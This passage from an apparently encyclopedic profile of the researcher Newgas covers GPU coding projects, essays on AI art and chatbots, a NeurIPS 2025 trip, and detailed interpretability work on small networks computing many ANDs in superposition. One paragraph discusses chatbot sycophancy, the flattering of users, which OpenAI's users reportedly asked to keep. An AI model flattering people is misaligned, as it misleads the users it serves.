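The last version is about 120 times faster than the first. Moving data in and out of memory takes most of the time in this task, and storing a cell in one bit instead of eight cuts the data to an eighth. ChatGPT wrote the code for that version. Newgas also tried Triton, an easier language for the same job, but couldn't match CUDA's speed with it. A reader pointed out that Newgas's estimate of the fastest possible time was wrong, because a program can calculate several steps in the chip's fast local memory before writing the result back. Newgas agreed, and admitted to having thought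 of this and then forgotten it.

Newgas summarised these projects on LessWrong, along with an attempt to control how much attention a model gives to each of its instructions. One reader liked them but found it hard to call them safety research. The reader thought they were mainly useful for improving general machine-learning skills, and that it wasn't clear what danger they addressed.

Newgas had already acknowledged that the graphics-card exercise was more a way to develop engineering skills than useful research. The quiz had a slightly more serious purpose. Tests made for people come with human answers to compare against, and Newgas thought they might give a rough map of the personalities a model can adopt, though a quiz about wizards does little to develop that idea. Another reason Newgas gave for doing short projects was that they were a welcome break from the often frustrating "Actual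 Research" at MATS.

### Opinions about AI

Newgas's essays on AI are more often about its effects on art and society than about catastrophe. *Trainright*, from around the end of 2023, is about image generators. Newgas acknowledges complaints that they destroy jobs and learn from copyrighted pictures without permission, but doesn't want a ban, because cheaper art lets more people make things. Newgas gives the small examples of a friend's personalised Christmas cards and a murder mystery that Newgas wrote with ChatGPT in little more time than it took to play, and hoped that small comics and games would benefit next. To keep these benefits and still answer the complaints, Newgas turns to a solution that has lasted for centuries, "though imperfect". This is apparently copyright, judging by the title and a picture from *Steamboat Willie*, the early Mickey Mouse film.

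Newgas is more worried in *An Uncanny Moat* (2024). The essay starts from the uncanny valley, the observation that people find an almost realistic artificial human more disturbing than a cartoon. Early image generators, which gave people extra fingers, were in that valley, and Newgas expected AI to get out of it very soon. He argues that society depends on a clear line between humans and everything else, and that convincing chatbots threaten to blur it. He calls this "something we need to fight". He leaves aside whether a chatbot could deserve moral consideration. The moat of the title is presumably a gap that people would keep open on purpose.

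In *A Technique of Pure Reason*, from the first half of 2025, Newgas predicted that developers would stop concentrating on knowledgeable, articulate chatbots and build leaner models that know less but reason relatively well, with separate tools to supply the rest. In a LessWrong comment, Newgas suggested a way to train such a model during distillation, where a small model learns from a larger one. The large model could write out the knowledge a task needs, and the small one could do all the reasoning from there.

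A later post, *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, argues against a common description of what language models do. The phrase is common because the models produce text one token at a time.

Newgas has also commented on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users. When OpenAI released a less sycophantic model, many users demanded the old one back. Newgas thought OpenAI could conclude either that sycophancy is terrifying or that it sells, and hoped the company would "pick the right one". In the same discussion, Newgas raised the possibility of companies competing for market share instead of intelligence. Newgas thought this unlikely, but potentially good for anyone who wants AI development to pause.

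### Timaeus

By the end of 2025 Newgas had joined Timaeus, and went to NeurIPS, the year's largest academic AI conference, partly to represent it. *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025*, posted on 14 December 2025, describes the visit but doesn't give Newgas's job title. According to *Jesse Hoogland*, MATS's profile of Timaeus's executive director, Timaeus is a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how networks learn, to AI safety. The job brought Newgas back to interpretability, one of the theory's main uses in AI safety.

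It was Newgas's first academic conference in person, and Newgas also presented a poster at an interpretability workshop during the trip. Timaeus had no paper at the conference, so Newgas acted as its "semi-official representative" while admitting to only a "tenuous grasp" of its work. Several people there had tried reading about singular learning theory and given up because it was too hard, and Newgas hoped to write a gentler introduction.

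Newgas counted perhaps half a dozen posters on safety in the main programme, about 0.1% of the total, and found much more on the subject at the workshops. Speakers at the interpretability workshop discussed the field's recent difficulties or offered ways forward, which Newgas found interesting but "not the most uplifting". About half the companies in the exhibition hall were finance firms, and two of Newgas's former employers were represented.

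Newgas most enjoyed a back room for creative uses of AI, which had an autocompleting piano and a device that turned photographs into smells. The room felt closer to the independent games scene than Everything Procedural had earlier that year. Only four of about a dozen talks at Everything Procedural were about AI, and the general attitude there was that AI should stay a niche tool. Newgas preferred the experimenters, but doubted that they cared much about the job losses and copyright problems that worried the game developers.

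In 2026, Timaeus researchers joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team in a new nonprofit, first called Sequent and then Resolution. Clark (2026) reported on the nonprofit in *Import AI 461* in June. According to the announcement, four of the seven founders came from Timaeus, and other Timaeus researchers, who are not named, are also joining. No public page confirms whether Newgas joined, so the NeurIPS post of 14 December 2025 is the latest evidence of Newgas's role.

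Newgas kept blogging throughout this period, publishing 23 posts in 2025, more than in any earlier year, and at least 14 in 2026. In one recent post he analyzes another level generator, the one for the Gnomish Mines in *NetHack*.

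## How small networks compute many ANDs at once

In the main research project of 2025, Newgas trained very small networks to compute thousands of logical ANDs with fewer neurons than ANDs, then worked out how they did it. These networks are toy models, small enough to study completely. Newgas announced the work on 27 March 2025 in *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* (2025) and directed blog readers to the full account on LessWrong. A rewritten version, the paper *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025), followed in July.

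### Superposition and compressed computation

A layer of neurons produces a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Many researchers think that networks represent each feature as a direction in this space. A layer of 1,000 neurons has room for 1,000 features if their directions must all be perpendicular, but far more if the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small networks that used this extra room, and called the phenomenon superposition.

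The drawback of superposition is interference, meaning that reading one feature also picks up a little of every other feature that is on. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 3%. A feature that is on should read 1. If three other features are on, the error is around 0.05. If 300 are on, the error is around 0.55 and the reading is nearly useless. Superposition therefore needs sparse features, meaning that only a few are on at once.

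Superposition is a way of storing features, but a network also has to calculate new ones. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit, gave the first lower bounds on how many neurons this requires. The number of neurons needed to store n features grows only like log n, while a network design flexible enough to compute any chosen list of n ANDs needs roughly √n. Newgas concluded that networks are likely to run short of neurons for calculation even when they have plenty for storage.

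Compressed computation means computing more functions than there are neurons, by sharing neurons among them. Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 and distinguished it from computation in superposition, where the inputs already overlap. Newgas studied only the sharing of neurons and kept every input and output separate.

### The Universal-AND problem

The AND of two inputs is 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. The Universal-AND problem is to compute the AND of every pair in a large set of inputs, only a few of which are 1 at once. With 100 inputs, there are 4,950 pairs. Adler and Shavit credit the problem to Dmitry Vaintrob, Jake Mendel and Kaarel Hänni.

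The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair. Each neuron applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(v₁ + v₂ − 1) is the AND of v₁ and v₂. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) found a way to use far fewer neurons when there are very many inputs. They connect each neuron to a small random set of inputs, with a weight of 1 for each and a constant of −1, so its output is positive only when at least two of its inputs are on. To read the AND of a pair, they average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both inputs. Other active inputs occasionally activate the same neurons, but this is rare when few inputs are on and each neuron has few connections.

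Their proof shows that such a network exists but isn't much use for building one. The number of neurons it requires grows like log⁸ m, where m is the number of inputs. For 100 inputs, log⁸ m is about 200,000 with natural logarithms, or forty times the number of pairs. For a million inputs, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives about 25 billion, using base-2 logarithms. The proof also doesn't show whether ordinary training would find the same solution, which Newgas set out to test.

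### What training produced

Newgas's model has two steps:

y = ReLU(Wv + b)

z = Ry + c

Here v is the list of 100 inputs, W holds the weights of 1,000 neurons, b adds a constant to each neuron's sum, and y is the neurons' output. In the second step, the readout, each answer in z is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs plus a constant. The readout has no ReLU of its own, so all the logic has to happen in the neurons. Newgas gave the readout plenty of weights so that only the number of neurons would be limited.

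By default, exactly three inputs were on in each training example, so only three of the 4,950 ANDs were true. A network that always answered 0 would be right 99.94% of the time. Newgas therefore weighted the errors to give equal total weight to three groups of pairs: those with neither input on, one on, and both on. The training also used weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

After long training, each neuron's weights took only two values, one positive (u, typically 0.1) and one negative (l, typically −0.25). About three quarters of the weights were u, although Newgas elsewhere calls the split roughly even, and there was no visible pattern in which inputs got which value. None of the weights were zero, so every neuron responded to every input and contributed to every output. In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, most weights are zero.

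Newgas found this dense circuit at almost every network size. Even with 4,950 neurons, enough for each AND to have its own, the network spread every calculation over all the neurons. When about ten or more inputs were on, training often failed to produce the circuit, especially in networks with no more neurons than inputs. Instead, the network just added the two inputs together, or its first layer stayed at its random starting values.

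To see how the circuit works, take any two inputs, v₁ and v₂, and sort the neurons by their weights for those two. If three quarters of the weights are u, 1,000 neurons divide roughly as follows:

- Class A, about 560 neurons, has u for both inputs.
- Class B1, about 190, has u for v₁ and l for v₂.
- Class B2, about 190, has l for v₁ and u for v₂.
- Class C, about 60, has l for both.

Suppose the constant b is 0.05 and all other inputs are off. If only v₁ is on, a B1 neuron outputs 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. If v₂ is on too, its sum is 0.1 − 0.25 + 0.05 = −0.1, which ReLU turns into 0. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the table:

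| Output of | Both off | Only v₁ on | Only v₂ on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Class B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Class C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout, 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row is the AND of v₁ and v₂. With one input on, class A and one of the B classes both output 0.15 and cancel. With both on, only class A outputs anything, so the total is 4 × 0.25 = 1. The readout weights Newgas measured in the trained network closely matched this combination.

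In practice a third input is usually also on. It raises some neurons' sums by 0.1 and lowers others by 0.25, more or less at random. The readout averages over all the neurons in each class, so much of this noise cancels. With fewer neurons the circuit still works, but its answers are noisier.

### Why XOR is readable too

The four classes respond differently enough that any truth table for two inputs can be written as a weighted sum of their responses. The same neurons can therefore be used to compute OR, XOR (which is 1 when exactly one input is on) or any other function of the two inputs. Newgas used this to explain a puzzle that the researcher Sam Marks raised in 2024: researchers can often read the XOR of two features from a language model's activations, even when the model has no obvious use for it.

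Newgas's explanation is that if a network has to compute any logic involving two features, the neurons that compute it also make the features' XOR readable. This may be true even of unrelated features. A network that has to compute two separate sets of ANDs might use all its neurons for both, because averaging over more neurons reduces the error. That would also make combinations across the two sets readable.

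Marks was worried about what this means for linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations that researchers train to detect a feature. If v₂ is always off in the training data, v₁ and the XOR of v₁ and v₂ are identical. A probe might learn the XOR by mistake, and would then give the wrong answer whenever v₂ was on. Newgas replied that XOR needs larger weights, which training normally discourages. In the example above, the two readouts are:

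- v₁ = 4A + (8/3)B1 − 4B2 − (8/3)C
- XOR = (20/3)B1 + (20/3)B2 − (40/3)C

The absolute values of the weights add up to about 13.3 for v₁ and 26.7 for XOR. The paper's formula for v₁ swaps B1 and B2, so it actually gives v₂. With only v₁ on, for instance, its A and B1 terms cancel and the others are zero, so the result is 0 instead of 1. The error doesn't affect the argument, because the weights are the same size either way. Newgas adds that one common penalty on weights can reverse the preference, though a probe would still favour one of the two readings.

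### Why dense and not sparse?

Newgas also tried to explain why training finds the dense circuit instead of the sparse construction. The explanation compares the variance of the error in each answer, which is the average squared size of the noise. If s inputs are on, and each adds u or l to a neuron's sum at random, the noise in that sum has a variance of (u − l)² s p(1 − p), where p is the share of weights equal to u. A dense circuit has more noise in each neuron but many more neurons to average over. With d neurons, Newgas estimated that the variance of an answer grows like

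- s²/d for the dense circuit, and
- s/(√d log² m) for the sparse construction.

The dense circuit has an extra factor of s because its readout weights must grow with √s to separate the four classes. It performs better when s is smaller than √d/log² m.

This works for very large networks, but not for the one Newgas trained. With 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, √d is 31.6 and log² m is 21.2, using natural logarithms and ignoring constant factors. The dense circuit should then do better only when s, the number of active inputs, is below about 1.5, but Newgas used three. At s = 3, it would need more than about 4,000 neurons to do better, which is almost enough for one per AND. Restoring the constants in Newgas's formulas makes the dense circuit look even worse.

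The formula for the sparse construction is also a poor guide at this size. It sets the chance of a connection at log² m/√d, which here is 0.67, so each "sparse" neuron would connect to about two thirds of the inputs. If three inputs are on and a given pair is off, the neurons used to read that pair would output about 1 on average instead of 0. The variance doesn't include this error because it measures only the scatter around the average.

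Weight decay is probably a better explanation. Newgas had suggested it in March, before giving the variance argument. Weight decay usually penalises each weight in proportion to its square, so ten weights of 0.1 incur a tenth of the penalty of a single weight of 1. This favours spreading a calculation over many neurons, whatever the size of the network. Newgas did not report a run without weight decay, which would have tested this directly.

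### Objections and limits

Linda Linsefors and Kola Ayonrinde reviewed a draft of the LessWrong post. After publication, a reader who had also seen the draft pointed out that Hänni and colleagues had already described a dense solution with random weights drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Newgas replied that the exact distribution makes little difference. Two-valued weights are easier to analyse and probably somewhat more efficient, because every neuron contributes fully, whereas some Gaussian weights are close to zero. The paper mentions the Gaussian solution in a footnote and an appendix, but still lists the circuit as a "novel construction".

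Newgas's circuit and the one from Hänni and colleagues use the same rule to read a pair of inputs: add the neurons whose weights for the two inputs have the same sign, and subtract those whose weights have opposite signs. In Newgas's circuit, A and C are the same-sign classes and B1 and B2 are the opposite-sign ones, so the rule becomes A + C − B1 − B2. Newgas adds evidence that training leads to a circuit of this kind, an account of the two-valued weights, and the extension to other truth tables.

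When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout followed a similar pattern and the error was worse only by a constant factor. Newgas therefore accepted another possible reading of the results, that if a network mixes sparse inputs randomly enough, a suitable readout can extract any Boolean logic from it, with some error. Finding an AND in a trained network doesn't show that the network uses it, since ANDs can be read even from random networks. Shi and colleagues draw the same warning from the earlier Gaussian result.

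Newgas didn't run a full sweep of network sizes and numbers of active inputs, couldn't explain the values of u, l and p, and described parts of the analysis as unproven approximations. When the number of active inputs varied across training examples, the weights no longer fell into two values, and Newgas doubted that such a clean pattern would appear outside toy models. The broader idea, that networks may tend to use many shared, noisy calculations rather than a few separate, reliable ones, would matter more if it held in large models. Researchers often look for a circuit by searching for a small set of important connections, which would miss a calculation spread over every neuron. In March, Newgas knew of indirect evidence for such circuits in language models but "no solid example".

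### Other toy models

A critique with a similar title concerns a different model, a network trained by Braun and colleagues that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, first presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) found that the network's advantage came from an unintended feature of its design. A connection that bypassed the neurons mixed a little of each input into the other inputs' target answers, and the network did well by fitting that mixture. Without the mixing, it did no better than a network that computes 50 of the functions and ignores the rest. Newgas's model has no such connection and its targets are exact ANDs, so this criticism doesn't apply to it.

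Stefan Heimersheim, one of the critics, later worked with Ferreira da Silva to train a version of Braun's model in which functions share neurons. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), they removed the bypass and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. This penalizes large errors more heavily, so ignoring half the functions no longer works well. The network then computed all 100 functions about equally well, using five to seven of its 50 neurons for each. Each neuron served 10 to 12 functions. When they moved one function's pattern of activity onto another's neurons, the network's strongest output switched to the second function in every pair they tested.

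That solution is sparse, and resembles the construction by Hänni and colleagues much more than Newgas's circuit does. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks on Boolean formulas and found that the inputs to each AND shared a particular set of neurons, which overlapped with the sets for other ANDs. The sharing may be more selective here because a formula contains only certain ANDs, whereas the Universal-AND problem pairs every input with every other, so no small group of inputs can have neurons to itself. Training doesn't always produce dense circuits, and the result seems to depend on the task and on how the researchers measure error.

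*The Ball and the Box*, a theoretical paper by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), cites Newgas's paper as a study of learned Universal-AND circuits. They examine how many dimensions a layer needs when it stores features in random directions and a separate unit reads each AND. For very large networks, the answer can differ by a factor of eight, depending on whether the units' thresholds are optimised and how errors are counted. Because each AND has its own unit, their model does not address the shortage of neurons that Newgas studied.

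### Smaller experiments

Newgas also reported several less successful projects on LessWrong, calling the first batch failures. Readers complained that the results still showed something, so Newgas called the next batch "minor" instead.

The most closely related one was a toy model of memorisation. Newgas trained small networks to memorise random true-or-false facts, although the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had called the subject "cursed". The networks could store about two bits per parameter (a weight or constant), so 10,000 facts would need roughly 5,000 parameters. Newgas later learned that this was a standard result. It may help explain why models still work when their weights are stored with much less precision, and Newgas tentatively predicted that performance would drop sharply below two bits per weight. The circuits made little sense because they relied on coincidences in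 the random facts, which Newgas thought partly explained why Nanda had called the subject cursed.

Newgas also studied how language models multiply. Subhash Kantamneni had shown that they represent numbers partly as angles and use trigonometry to add them. Adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product, so Newgas looked for a similar trick with logarithms. Newgas found a direction in the activations that tracked the logarithm of a number, but removing it had no significant effect on the model, and there was no sign of the angles. Newgas concluded that models probably don't multiply the way they add.

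Newgas also tried ITDA, Patrick Leask's new kind of sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder builds a large dictionary of features and describes each set of activations as a combination of a few of them. ITDA dictionaries are much easier to train than ordinary ones. Newgas found a small change that improved their reconstructions by 10%, but wasn't convinced that the features were good enough to justify more work.

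People often write "MUST NOT" in capitals when they want a chatbot to take an instruction seriously. In the last project from the MATS summer, Newgas wanted a way to adjust the strength of each instruction separately. Newgas found a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to capital letters and added it to chosen words. Early results were promising, but in a more advanced model any change made the words less prominent, perhaps because the model found them harder to read. A second attempt, using a direction learned from training data, gave similarly confusing results. Newgas still considered the idea plausible.
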